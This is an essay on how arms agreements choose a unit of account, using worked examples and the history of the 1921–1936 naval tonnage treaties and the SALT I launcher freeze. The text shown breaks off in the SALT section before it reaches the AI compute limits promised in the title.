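# Choosing What to Count in Arms Ceilings, from Warship Tonnage to AI Compute

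## What a unit of account does in an arms agreement

An arms ceiling is an agreed upper limit on how much of some weapon a state may hold. Every ceiling needs a unit of account, the quantity in which negotiators write the limit and each side counts what it has. Governments have used warship tonnage, missile launchers, warheads, soldiers, tanks and centrifuges. People who want limits on artificial intelligence have proposed arithmetic operations and computer chips. Negotiators also bargain over the unit, because it largely determines who appears to be ahead, who has to scrap what, what the other side's satellites or inspectors must look for, and which improvements the agreement leaves unrestricted.

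A ceiling also needs counting rules, which turn real holdings into a treaty number. Inspectors may count the actual weapons, or the parties may agree on a figure that everyone knows is false. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010, each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010), this is probably because air forces normally keep their bombers' nuclear weapons in storage, so an inspector who looked inside the aircraft would see nothing to count. When the White House announced the treaty, Kristensen (2010), who tracks nuclear arsenals at the Federation of American Scientists, said that it reduced the limit on deployed warheads "but not the number".

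START I, the US–Soviet treaty of 1991, was more explicit about this. The State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, an annex to the treaty, defines a warhead as "a unit of account used for counting" toward the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* points out that the treaty never uses the word for a physical object. The object on the end of the missile is called a "reentry vehicle". By the same logic, a launcher in service counted as holding a missile even when it was empty.

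### Missiles, launchers and warheads

Much of the argument about units grew up around long-range nuclear weapons, and it takes a small vocabulary for granted.

A ballistic missile burns its rockets early in flight and then coasts to its target. An intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, is a land-based one with a range above 5,500 kilometres. SALT II, the 1979 US–Soviet treaty (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*), uses that figure because it is the shortest distance between the continental territories of the two countries, measured from the north-eastern border of one to the north-western border of the other. A submarine-launched ballistic missile, or SLBM, serves the same purpose from the sea. A heavy bomber is an aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons over similar distances. "Delivery vehicle" covers both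 missiles and bombers.

A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle from which a crew fires a missile. Except in START I's accounting, a warhead is one nuclear weapon. On a missile, it travels inside a reentry vehicle, a roughly conical shell that protects it on the way down through the atmosphere, and negotiators often count reentry vehicles instead of warheads. MIRV stands for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles. One missile carries several, and a device called the bus releases each towards its own target. Throw-weight is the weight a missile can send towards its target, including the reentry vehicles, the bus, any decoys and the release gear.

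Diplomats use the phrase "national technical means" for monitoring the other side from outside its borders. It covers satellite photography, radar, and the interception of telemetry, the radio signals a missile transmits about its performance during a test flight.

### Two invented forces

Which of two missile forces is ahead can depend on the unit used to compare them. Suppose Force A has 1,000 missiles, each with its own silo, one warhead and 1 tonne of throw-weight. Force B has 500 missiles, each with its own silo, three warheads and 1.5 tonnes of throw-weight. A leads in launchers by 1,000 to 500 and in throw-weight by 1,000 tonnes to 750, but B leads in warheads by 1,500 to 1,000.

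Real forces have shown the same reversal. According to the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), a panel that advised President Reagan on missiles, the Soviet Union had more submarine missiles than the United States (950 to 568) but fewer warheads on them (almost 2,000 to about 5,000).

Now let A and B agree on an equal ceiling, set at whatever the weaker side already has in the chosen unit.

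| Equal ceiling | A scraps | B scraps | A keeps | B keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 launchers | 500 missiles | nothing | 500 missiles, 500 warheads, 500 tonnes | 500 missiles, 1,500 warheads, 750 tonnes |
| 1,000 warheads | nothing | 167 missiles | 1,000 missiles, 1,000 warheads, 1,000 tonnes | 333 missiles, 999 warheads, 499.5 tonnes |
| 750 tonnes of throw-weight | 250 missiles | nothing | 750 missiles, 750 warheads, 750 tonnes | 500 missiles, 1,500 warheads, 750 tonnes |

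Lowering each ceiling by a fifth makes both sides cut, but by different amounts. A limit of 400 launchers requires A to cut 600 missiles and B to cut 100. A limit of 800 warheads requires A to cut 200 missiles and B to cut 234. A limit of 600 tonnes requires A to cut 400 and B to cut 100. Each limit is the same for both sides, yet A's delegation will find sound reasons to count warheads and B's will find sound reasons to count launchers, without either having to misstate any figures.

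Each side will go on building after the cuts. Under the launcher ceiling, A can replace its 500 remaining missiles with three-warhead missiles like B's, tripling its warheads while its launcher count stays at 500. Under the throw-weight ceiling, A uses a tonne per warhead while B uses half a tonne. If A matches B, its 750 tonnes will carry 1,500 warheads instead of 750. The warhead ceiling prevents both increases, but it still lets each side make its warheads more powerful or more accurate, which is presumably why the Commission asked for equal numbers of warheads "of roughly equivalent yield".

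The launcher ceiling also makes A easier to disarm in a surprise attack. Before any agreement, B has one and a half warheads for each of A's silos. After A scraps half its force to reach the equal limit, B has three. The Commission made the same objection to launcher limits in general, arguing that cutting launchers raises the number of warheads available for each target when warheads far outnumber launchers.

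Counting warheads does not solve the problem by itself. If B meets the warhead ceiling by scrapping 167 missiles, A can aim its 1,000 warheads at 333 silos, about three each, instead of at 500, two each. B would do better to take one warhead off every missile and keep all 500 silos. Over time, it could do better still by rebuilding its force as 1,000 single-warhead missiles, so that neither side had more than one warhead for each of the other's silos. The Commission wanted both superpowers to move in roughly this direction.

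The counting rule determines whether B can comply by the easier course of removing warheads from its missiles. Suppose the parties adopt a type rule, which counts every missile of a type as carrying the largest number of warheads anyone has seen on that type in a test. If B once tested its missile with four, its 500 missiles count as 2,000 warheads whatever they carry, so removing warheads doesn't lower its count. B must instead cut its force to 250 missiles, and since each of those counts as four warheads, it may as well load a fourth on each.

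Lowenthal (1982), in *The START Proposal*, worked through the same effect with real American missiles for the Congressional Research Service. The 550 Minuteman III missiles on land carried three warheads each, or 1,650 in total, but the type had been flight-tested with seven, which makes 3,850. The 320 Poseidon missiles at sea carried nine or ten each, or at most 3,200, but the type had been flight-tested with fourteen, which makes 4,480. The same missiles therefore counted as at most 4,850 warheads by the number carried, which was under the limit of 5,000 missile warheads that the United States was then proposing, or as 8,330 by the number tested, which was two thirds over it. Lowenthal also noted the incentive to load each missile to its tested maximum.

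### Five tests of a unit

No unit is best for every purpose, but the same five questions apply to tons of battleship and to tonnes of throw-weight:

1. Does the unit track the danger?
2. Can the parties define it?
3. Can the other side check it?
4. How easily can a party gain strength without raising its count?
5. Can both sides accept the result?

A unit tracks the danger if the count rises and falls with what people fear. Thomas Schelling, a founder of arms control theory, thought that negotiators had lost sight of this. Arms Control Wonk (2013), a specialist blog, quotes his complaint about "the shift of interest from the character of weapons to their numbers". The Scowcroft Commission said it would be "destabilizing in the extreme" to treat the SS-18, a very large Soviet missile with up to ten warheads, as equal to the small single-warhead missile it wanted the United States to build,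 just because each was one missile.

But people can apply this test only if they first agree on what the danger is. Wrenn (1982) reports in *Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START)*, another paper for the Congressional Research Service, that some experts thought a Soviet strike on America's silos was theoretically possible but had no practical significance. Anyone who held that view had much less reason to care about a unit that singled out large land-based missiles.

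A treaty must define its unit of account precisely, which is only partly a job for lawyers. Even for "launcher", the drafters of START I had to separate silos in service from silos for testing, for training and for launching satellites. Throw-weight is much harder to define. The bus, which releases the reentry vehicles, has a small engine of its own, so someone has to decide where the rocket stops and the payload begins. The SALT II negotiators excluded from throw-weight any releasing device that can add more than 1,000 metres per second to the speed of its reentry vehicles. Even specialists use the term loosely. In June 1982 Lowenthal put the throw-weight of the American ICBM force at about 2.2 million pounds. In December Wrenn, at the same research service, put it at approximately 4 million. The larger figure probably includes the submarine missiles.

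Large, fixed objects are easier to check. Silos are relatively hard to conceal, as Wrenn noted, while missiles, their warheads and their throw-weight are all less visible. Lowenthal thought that the first US–Soviet limits covered launchers partly for this reason. Warheads are harder to count because nobody can tell from outside how many are on a missile in a closed silo. However, an observer can watch test flights to see how many reentry vehicles the bus releases, and type rules are designed to make use of this. To measure throw-weight, the observer has to follow a test from launch to reentry, intercept the telemetry and calculate the weight from it, and the other side can encrypt the signals. Observers also learn less once a new missile's owners can rely on it, because tests then become sporadic. Harold Brown, a former US defense secretary, told the Senate that reaching this point takes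 20 to 30 test flights.

A unit that suits today's monitoring may fit tomorrow's weapons poorly. A history from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, describes the verification arrangements of the early 1970s as products of late-1960s experience with mid-1960s weapons. Governments also do not always mean what they say about verification. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that objections about verification may express a real wish for enforceable agreements, or may be a convenient way for a government that does not want limits to prevent agreement.

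A party can gain strength under an unchanged count in two ways. It can legally improve something the unit leaves out, as when A fits three warheads where it had one. The Commission blamed limits on launchers and missiles for "an incentive to build launchers and missiles as large as possible", and added that economics also favoured large missiles, since a few big ones carry a given number of warheads more cheaply than many small ones. A party can also break out, moving rapidly past the limit with capacity that the agreement left in place. Lowenthal warned that if a treaty limits missiles but leaves the surplus silos standing, a government could secretly put extra missiles in them. Breakout is a greater danger under low ceilings, because a hundred hidden warheads add 2 per cent to a force of 5,000 but 10 per cent to a force of 1,000.

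Acceptance comes last in the list, but governments often consider it first, and they have to settle the question at home before they meet the other side. Wrenn reports that in 1982 the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department seem to have wanted throw-weight as the unit of account, while Secretary of State Alexander Haig argued for an opening offer closer to past practice because Soviet negotiators would find it easier to accept. The administration's own figures supported Haig's argument. Under a ceiling of 5,000 missile warheads, the United States would have had to cut 2,452 and the Soviet Union 2,400. Under a throw-weight ceiling at the American level, the Soviet Union would have had to cut about 7 million pounds and the United States nothing.

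Negotiators can make a unit easier to accept by limiting a total and letting each party decide what makes it up. A single ceiling over several kinds of weapon is called an aggregate, and each party's right to choose its own combination beneath it is called freedom to mix. SALT II explicitly granted that right but restricted it with sublimits, which are lower ceilings on one kind of weapon within the aggregate. The Commission preferred simple aggregates, reasoning that each side would naturally want to configure its own forces and that nobody could foresee the effects of detailed restrictions. But an aggregate makes all the weapons it covers interchangeable. If a bomber and a missile each count as one delivery vehicle, a party may scrap a bomber to build a missile, even if the two are not equally dangerous.

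## 1921–1936: Limiting navies by the ton

The Washington conference of 1921–22 set limits by weight on the world's five strongest navies, those of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, called the conference when an expensive race to build warships was about to start. The United States and Japan both had large programmes under way, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on the naval history blog Naval Gazing. Britain would once have outbuilt them, but the First World War had left it nearly bankrupt.

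The Americans looked for a unit to measure navies before the conference opened, as Braisted (1991) describes in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. In the summer of 1921 the assistant secretary of the navy asked the General Board, a committee of senior officers, what constituted a "naval unit", and two weeks later Hughes asked for a "yardstick". The Board treated capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers) as the ultimate measure of naval power and added up their tonnage.

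A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside when afloat, which equals the ship's own weight. Weight is a crude measure of fighting power, but guns, armour and engines are all heavy, and a light ship can't carry much of them. Counting ships would have been simpler, but it would have treated very different ships as equals. The capital ships that governments kept under the treaty ranged from Italy's *Napoli*, at 12,600 metric tons, to Britain's *Hood*, at 41,200 tons. A limit on the number of ships would also have encouraged every navy to build the largest ones it could afford, much as launcher limits later encouraged large missiles.

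### How tons became 5:5:3

The General Board wanted parity with Britain and a clear lead over Japan. It proposed 1,000,000 tons of capital ships each for Britain and the United States, and 600,000 for Japan. Hughes chose a cheaper plan, which his advisers called "stop now". The three powers would abandon most of the ships they were building, scrap many old ones and end up with about half the Board's figures in the same proportions. Japan held out for 70 per cent of the American tonnage, which its planners thought they needed to win in the western Pacific. It accepted 60 per cent in return for a ban on new bases and fortifications across most of that region, a concession that the tonnage figures did not reflect.

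The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) gives the agreed totals, in tons of 2,240 pounds:

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

Each capital-ship total was a multiple of 35,000 tons, the most a new capital ship could weigh, so the Americans and British could each eventually have fifteen ships of that size, the Japanese nine, and the French and Italians five each. These ceilings applied to replacements, and under the treaty's timetable the three largest navies would not reach fifteen, fifteen and nine new ships until the early 1940s. Until then, each navy kept ships named in the treaty, and their tonnage did not quite fit the 5:5:3 ratio.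 After some final exchanges of old ships for new, the United States would have 525,850 tons, Britain 558,950 and Japan 301,320, a ratio of about 5:5.3:2.9.

Those last exchanges came from a dispute over *Mutsu*, a new Japanese battleship that schoolchildren's donations had largely paid for. Hughes wanted Japan to scrap it, but the Japanese refused. To compensate, the Americans finished two battleships they had planned to scrap, and the British built two new ones.

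The treaty also limited individual ships. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun with a bore of more than 16 inches. A carrier could weigh up to 27,000 tons, though each navy could have two of up to 33,000 tons. Any other warship could weigh up to 10,000 tons. Neither carriers nor these other warships could carry guns larger than 8 inches.

This last group included cruisers, the medium-sized ships that scouted for the fleet and guarded trade routes, and had no limit on its total tonnage. Hughes had proposed one, but the British answered that they needed 70 cruisers to police the empire, and after a heated dispute the conference dropped the idea. A cruiser of exactly 10,000 tons became the strongest ship a government could build in unlimited numbers. By 1927 Time magazine was reporting that a limit on size without a limit on numbers had produced "a new type of super-cruiser".

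### What the treaty weighed

A ship's weight changes by thousands of tons between leaving port and coming home, so the negotiators had to specify what load to count. They created a new measure, standard displacement, which is the weight of a ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea". It includes guns, ammunition, food, drinking water and all other stores carried in war, but excludes fuel and reserve feed water, the spare fresh water for the boilers.

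According to Naval Gazing, the obvious choice would have been to weigh ships with a fixed fraction of their fuel and supplies on board, but the Americans objected because their ships had to carry enough fuel to cross the Pacific. Suppose an American cruiser needs 3,000 tons of oil and an Italian one, built for the Mediterranean, needs 1,000. If a full load of fuel counts towards a 10,000-ton limit, the American designer has 7,000 tons left for the rest of the ship and the Italian has 9,000. If fuel doesn't count, both have 10,000. The American ship would still be slightly weaker, presumably because its bigger tanks need a bigger hull, which does count.

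Both sides in any negotiation knew that no warship ever sailed in standard condition. HMS *Nelson*, one of the two battleships that Britain built under the treaty, weighed about 33,500 tons by the treaty's definition and about 38,000 tons fully loaded, so roughly 4,500 tons of the loaded ship did not count toward the ceiling.

Designers now had a reason to shift weight into whatever the definition left out. In the comments below a Naval Gazing article, its author mentions keeping a ship's normally liquid-filled torpedo protection dry most of the time so that the liquid would not count. A reader adds that the US Navy relabelled half the ammunition storage in one cruiser class as an emergency reserve. The limit also distorted ship designs. Captain Van Keuren, an American naval constructor, complained in 1930 that the 10,000-ton, 8-inch cruiser was "an artificial type", because its designers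 had sacrificed protection to fit the speed and heavy guns that the General Board demanded.

The Americans read the treaty more creatively for *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, two battlecruisers that they converted into carriers. The treaty allowed 33,000 tons for each, which proved too little. But another clause allowed navies to add up to 3,000 tons to existing ships as protection against aircraft and submarines, and the US Navy decided that this clause covered the conversions too. It listed the ships at 33,000 tons, with an asterisk, though they displaced 36,000.

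The treaty provided no inspectors to check a ship's tonnage. It required each government to report a new ship's standard displacement, length, beam (width) and draft (depth of hull under water), and a rival could use the dimensions to estimate how much water the hull displaced. Length and beam are hard to disguise, but draft is easier to misreport. Naval Gazing suggests that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent this way, beyond which the cheating would become increasingly obvious. It names Japan's *Mogami* class of cruisers as probably the worst case.

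The new definition did not apply to existing ships, which kept whatever tonnage their own navies had given them. Braisted relates that in 1927 the British revealed that they had listed their capital ships in "legend" tons, their own measure, and that the fleet came to some 604,000 standard tons. Because of this difference in measurement, the real ratio was closer to 6:5:3 than to the 5:5:3 that the Americans thought they had secured.

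Submarines needed a separate rule because they take in water to dive. The Washington treaty had left them out after Britain tried to ban them and France objected. The London treaty of 1930, available as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, defined a submarine's standard displacement as its weight on the surface, manned and equipped for war, without fuel, lubricating oil, fresh water or ballast water of any kind. The excluded fresh water included the crew's drinking water, which counted toward a battleship's displacement. The rule also excluded water in parts of the submarine's hull that were not watertight.

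### One total or several

After agreeing on how to define a ton, governments still had to decide which ships should share a ceiling. In 1926 the League of Nations convened a Preparatory Commission in Geneva to draft a general disarmament treaty, and its naval committee split over the question. France and its European allies wanted a single total for each navy, which each government could divide among ship types as it chose. Britain, the United States and Japan wanted a separate total for each class, as in the Washington treaty.

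France had already declared, when it ratified the Washington treaty in 1923, that the ratios for capital ships and carriers did not express the relative importance of each power's interests at sea, and that nobody could extend them to other types of ship. Class ceilings set by a fixed ratio suit a navy that wants ships of every class. A country that could not afford many battleships would waste part of its allowance under such ceilings, but a single total would let it use that tonnage for submarines, which Time called the "trump naval arm" of France and Italy.

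The objection to limiting only total tonnage was that 35,000 tons could be one battleship or seventeen large submarines, and a rival that knew only the total had to prepare for both. Diplomats returned to this argument when they debated freedom to mix in missile treaties. The Washington treaty had made a small concession to the French view by letting France and Italy divide their capital-ship tonnage among as many ships as they liked, provided that none exceeded 35,000 tons. The two camps moved closer in April 1929, when the American delegate accepted a French formula under which each navy would divide its total tonnage among classes of ship.

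By then the supporters of class ceilings had fallen out among themselves over what a class was.

### Geneva, 1927: many small cruisers or fewer large ones

Britain, the United States and Japan met in Geneva in the summer of 1927 to extend the tonnage limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The Americans proposed putting all cruisers in a single class, with 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain. They wanted to use their share for 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns. The United States had few overseas bases, and in 1922 it had promised not to build more in the western Pacific, so it needed cruisers that could steam long distances and survive once they arrived.

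The British wanted cruisers split into two classes, with a strict limit on heavy cruisers. Britain had bases almost everywhere and very long trade routes to patrol, so it cared more about the number of ships than their size. It asked for 70 to 75 cruisers, which Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's authority on arms limitation, calculated would total 600,000 tons.

No single tonnage figure could satisfy both. If Britain had spread the American maximum of 300,000 tons over 70 ships, each would have weighed about 4,300 tons, less than half the size of the cruisers the Americans intended to build. A ceiling of 600,000 tons would have given the British the number of ships they wanted but also allowed the Americans 60 ships of the largest type. The Americans raised their maximum to 400,000 tons, the most their General Board would accept. One British delegate became so abusive towards Jones that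 the head of the American delegation threatened to leave. The conference broke up on 4 August without an agreement. By February 1929 the United States had built, begun or authorized 23 heavy cruisers, the type the British had hoped to restrict.

No choice of ship classes could resolve the American General Board's complaint that equal tonnage would never mean equal sea power. The Board's reason was that Britain had its bases and five times as many large merchant ships suitable for conversion into cruisers. The Washington treaty even let owners strengthen merchant ships' decks in peacetime to take 6-inch guns. Those ships would matter more if agreements pushed navies towards smaller cruisers with 6-inch guns.

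Britain next tried a deal with France. Their 1928 compromise would have limited cruisers with guns of seven inches or more, but not those with smaller guns. The Americans rejected it. *Peace and Disarmament*, Richard Fanning's history of the period, quotes Jones's reply that "we must not close the spigot and leave the bunghole open". The Washington treaty had already left a similar gap by capping the total tonnage of battleships but not of cruisers.

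### The cruiser yardstick of 1929

If a ton of a large, new cruiser was worth more than a ton of a small, old one, negotiators could try to calculate the difference. Jones suggested a formula for this at the State Department in February 1929, and the diplomat Hugh Gibson proposed it publicly in Geneva in April. The formula would score each cruiser by its tonnage, age and guns, so that Britain and the United States could build different fleets and still call them equal.

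Gibson told a British official that the yardstick was ready "in the President's safe", but it was not. Hall's thesis *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936* (1982), based on both countries' archives, finds no justification for the remark. In June, Gibson had to explain that President Hoover had sent the yardstick back to the navy for "certain repairs and modifications". The General Board, which had never had one, replied that probably no one could calculate a ship's real combat value. The British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, wrote in a letter since published by the US State Department that "we can do little now without the yardstick".

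Secretary of State Henry Stimson came closest to an official version. His telegram of July 1929, the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)*, takes the new 10,000-ton, 8-inch cruiser as the standard and applies discounts to other cruisers for age and gun calibre. It leaves out speed and armour as "entirely relative to the other factors". The natural way to write this is:

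yardstick tons = displacement × age factor × gun factor

Stimson left the factors open, but Braisted found some of the values that American officers used. Jones rated a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun. He reasoned that crews could load the smaller gun by hand and fire it faster, so that it threw the same weight of shell in a given time, and that it was just as effective at normal battle ranges. He thought that a cruiser at the end of its twenty-year life was worth 60 per cent of a new one. The General Board said 50 per cent. Applied to three typical ships, with Jones's gun factor in both columns, these values give:

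| Cruiser | Actual tons | Yardstick tons, Jones's age value | Yardstick tons, General Board's age value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 8-inch guns | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| New, 6-inch guns | 7,000 | 6,720 | 6,720 |
| Twenty years old, 6-inch guns | 7,000 | 4,032 | 3,360 |

One new heavy cruiser counts as 1.4 of the old light cruisers by weight alone, 2.5 by Jones's values, and 3 by the Board's. The officers arrived at different values even though they were on the same side and had the same information.

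The gun factor was partly political, because once two countries have agreed to be equal, each gains by rating the other's weapons highly. A high score for the rival's fleet entitles a country to a bigger fleet of its own. Jones, who had insisted for years that America must have 8-inch cruisers, now valued Britain's 6-inch guns almost as highly. MacDonald, whose navy relied on light cruisers, told the Americans that their heavy ones were "worth almost an infinity of smaller craft". Both men may have been sincere, but the Americans kept the values in their formulas from the British, and MacDonald had to plead to see them.

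Stimson also tried a simpler scheme, which set fixed exchange rates between destroyers, light cruisers and heavy cruisers in steps of 10 per cent. In Hall's example, 8,100 tons of heavy cruisers equal 9,000 tons of light cruisers or 10,000 tons of destroyers, so a ton of the larger ship counts for more. His statement of the rule implies the reverse, but the example is probably correct, since everyone treated the heavy cruiser as the stronger ship. The General Board rejected the scheme because destroyers and cruisers did different jobs.

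The yardstick was only really used once, at the White House on 11 September 1929. By then MacDonald had come down from 70 cruisers to 50, totalling 339,000 tons. The General Board asked for the same tonnage, made up of twenty-one heavy cruisers, ten existing light cruisers and eight new light cruisers. Hoover wanted a lower figure and angrily told the admirals to apply a yardstick. They conceded that they could manage with five new light cruisers instead of eight if they allowed for age, since the American ships would be newer, and with four if they also allowed for gun calibre. They then refused to accept four as a fair measure of parity, even though the formula was theirs. After a second meeting everyone settled on five, which cut the American claim by 7 per cent, to 315,000 tons.

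In June Gibson had told the British that each side could simply state the smallest fleet it would accept, and that the yardstick "could be made to fit in with the result". Hall concludes that the yardstick was a way of justifying a settlement, never a basis for one. According to Stimson, even Jones once dismissed it as camouflage. It could also embarrass the Americans who had devised it. The newspaper report *Powers Navy Strength* records that in December the British journalist Hector Bywater used it to argue that the Royal Navy was greatly inferior to the US Navy in everything except small cruisers.

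### London, 1930: tons by gun class

After the White House meeting, a US State Department telegram reported that the two governments differed on only one point. The Americans wanted 21 heavy cruisers, and the British would accept 18, with lighter ships in place of the other three. MacDonald worried that Japan would demand cruisers in proportion to the American total. The American delegation gave way at the London conference in early 1930, over Jones's protests.

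The treaty contains no yardstick. It sorts cruisers by the size of their guns, with the line at 6.1 inches, and sets plain tonnage ceilings for each class:

| Tons allowed at the end of 1936 | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers, guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Cruisers, guns up to 6.1 inches | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
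| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The 1930 London Naval Treaty limited the United States to 18 heavy cruisers, Britain to 15 and Japan to 12. A navy could transfer tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 per cent of the receiving class's ceiling. The Americans could therefore add 14,350 tons of light cruisers by giving up the same tonnage of destroyers. No navy could transfer tonnage into heavy cruisers or submarines, the types that most worried its rivals.

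This was less ambitious than the yardstick but much easier to agree on, since anyone could measure a gun and nobody had to publicly assign a value to a six-year-old cruiser. The General Board had argued all along that tonnage by class was the most reliable measure, because age and gun factors depended on whoever chose them. According to *Peace and Disarmament*, Hoover and Stimson had also come to fear that a formula would focus public attention on endless technical disputes and push other countries into separate bilateral talks.

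Under the one exchange rate that survived, the United States could have 15,166 tons of light cruisers for each of its last three heavy cruisers that it chose not to build. A heavy cruiser weighed 10,000 tons, so a ton with 6-inch guns was apparently worth only 0.66 of a ton with 8-inch guns, far below Jones's 0.96. But the negotiators seem to have worked backwards from equal totals, as Gibson had suggested, and the figure probably has nothing to do with guns. With all 18 heavy cruisers, the American total was 323,500 tons, 15,500 less than the British 339,000. Dividing that shortfall by three and adding the 10,000 tons of each ship given up gives 15,166.

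Separate classes also helped Japan's government, which had wanted 70 per cent of the American fleet since 1921. It got 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines, or 70 per cent of the American total across the four classes. The Americans also agreed not to complete their last three heavy cruisers before 1936, 1937 and 1938. Until 1936, Japan would have twelve heavy cruisers to their fifteen. Each government could show people at home a number that it liked. The Spectator's *The Formula of Parity* (1929) had already called the Anglo-American version of this "a fiction", and added that it did not matter at all so long as countries kept their promise not to go to war. Hall thinks the fiction was useful, because it let Britain hand over naval supremacy to the United States with little friction and almost without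 noticing.

Designers looked for ways around the new boundaries, as they had with the old ones. One of Naval Gazing's readers notes that Japan gave its *Mogami* cruisers 6-inch guns on mountings the same size as those for 8-inch guns, so they counted as light cruisers but could become heavy ones with a change of turrets. Elsewhere, the drafters had tried to anticipate such workarounds. Warships of 600 to 2,000 tons were exempt from the ceilings only if they had no torpedoes, no more than four guns above 3 inches, none above 6.1 inches, and a designed speed of 20 knots or less. The treaty also closed a gap from 1922, when carriers of 10,000 tons or less had not counted as carriers.

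France and Italy did not join the ceilings on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The other three powers therefore included an escape clause. If a country outside the ceilings built enough ships to threaten one of them, that power could raise its own tonnage, and the other two could raise theirs in proportion.

### 1936: limits on ships without limits on fleets

Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. The treaty therefore expired at the end of 1936, on the same day as the tonnage ceilings of 1930. A new conference opened in London in December 1935. Japan demanded the same total tonnage as Britain and the United States, and walked out in January when they refused. The conference continued until 26 March 1936, according to the US State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935*.

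Britain, the United States and France then signed a treaty that did not limit total tonnage. It kept a maximum weight and gun size for each type of ship, including 35,000 tons for a battleship. The parties could no longer accept more than this. Limits on ship size are the same for every country, whereas a ceiling on whole fleets needs a ratio, which requires some countries to be weaker than others.

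Even so, the lines between types were still disputed. In a memorandum within the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis)* (1936), the General Board asked why a proposed new class of "light surface vessels" did not include all cruisers with guns of up to 6.1 inches. It also wanted any pause in building 10,000-ton cruisers worded so that nobody could read it as the end of the type. Like cruisers between 1922 and 1930, each battleship now had a maximum size, but a government could build as many as it could pay for.

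## 1969–1979: Launcher ceilings and sublimits in SALT

The first US–Soviet agreement on long-range missiles did nearly the opposite of the 1936 naval treaty by fixing the number of launchers but barely limiting the size of the missiles inside them. It came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in November 1969. In Moscow on 26 May 1972, President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty restricting missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement on the missiles themselves. The Interim Agreement was meant to keep missile forces steady while the two sides negotiated a fuller agreement.

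### What the freeze counted

The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Interim Agreement* (1972) contains no figure at all for land-based missiles. Each side simply promised not to start building more fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, though it could finish those already under construction. The Defense Department's history *SALT II* puts the resulting totals at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. For submarines, a protocol to the agreement gave numbers:

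| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine tubes in service or under construction | 656 | 740 |
| Most tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The Pentagon's history gives the American maximum as 744 tubes, but the protocol, which was the binding text, has 710.

To go from the first row to the second, a party had to scrap one older launcher for each new tube. *The Aftermath of SALT* notes that the United States had 54 ageing land-based Titan II missiles it could trade in this way, which matches the gap between 656 and 710. The trade would move missiles to sea but leave the US total at 1,710 launchers. The Soviet Union had about 2,350, according to the *SALT Fact Sheet* (Lodal and Sonnenfeldt 1974), which the National Security Council staff prepared for newspaper editors.

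The negotiators counted silos and tubes because satellites could see them. The agreement allowed no inspectors. It relied on each side's national technical means, and both sides promised not to interfere with these or deliberately hide anything. The replacement rule was also tied to an observable event, since a party had to begin dismantling its old launchers when the new submarine started sea trials.

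The agreement did not cover bombers, warheads, payload or mobile land-based launchers, although the American delegation said it would regard deployment of mobile launchers as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The United States accepted some 640 fewer launchers than the Soviet Union largely because it had advantages that the agreement did not count: it had more bombers and warheads, its missiles were more accurate, and it alone had MIRVs. It continued to fit MIRVs to missiles in its existing launchers. In *The Selling of SALT*, Christman (1979) reports that Paul Warnke, a former director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, liked to point out that the United States had added nearly three warheads a day under the agreement.

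The Soviet delegation wanted the count to include the missile submarines of America's NATO allies. It declared that if the allies built more, the Soviet Union could build more too. The Americans rejected this claim twice in three days.

### A larger missile in the same silo

The negotiators knew that a limit on launchers would give each side a reason to build larger missiles, and they tried to prevent the largest increases. Article II of the agreement barred either side from converting launchers for "light" ICBMs into launchers for "heavy" ones. The Soviet Union already had a heavy missile, the SS-9, and the Americans did not want it in hundreds more silos.

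But the agreement did not define "heavy". The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), a critical paper from a conservative think tank, reports that the Americans proposed a dividing line at a volume of 79 cubic metres. The Soviet negotiators replied that no line was necessary because both sides knew the difference. The American delegation then declared that it would treat any missile as heavy if it was significantly larger in volume than the Soviet SS-11, the largest light missile in service. This declaration did not bind the Soviet Union, which had not agreed to it.

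The two sides did agree that neither would enlarge a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15 per cent. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, described this limit to journalists as a check that would reinforce the ban on conversions.

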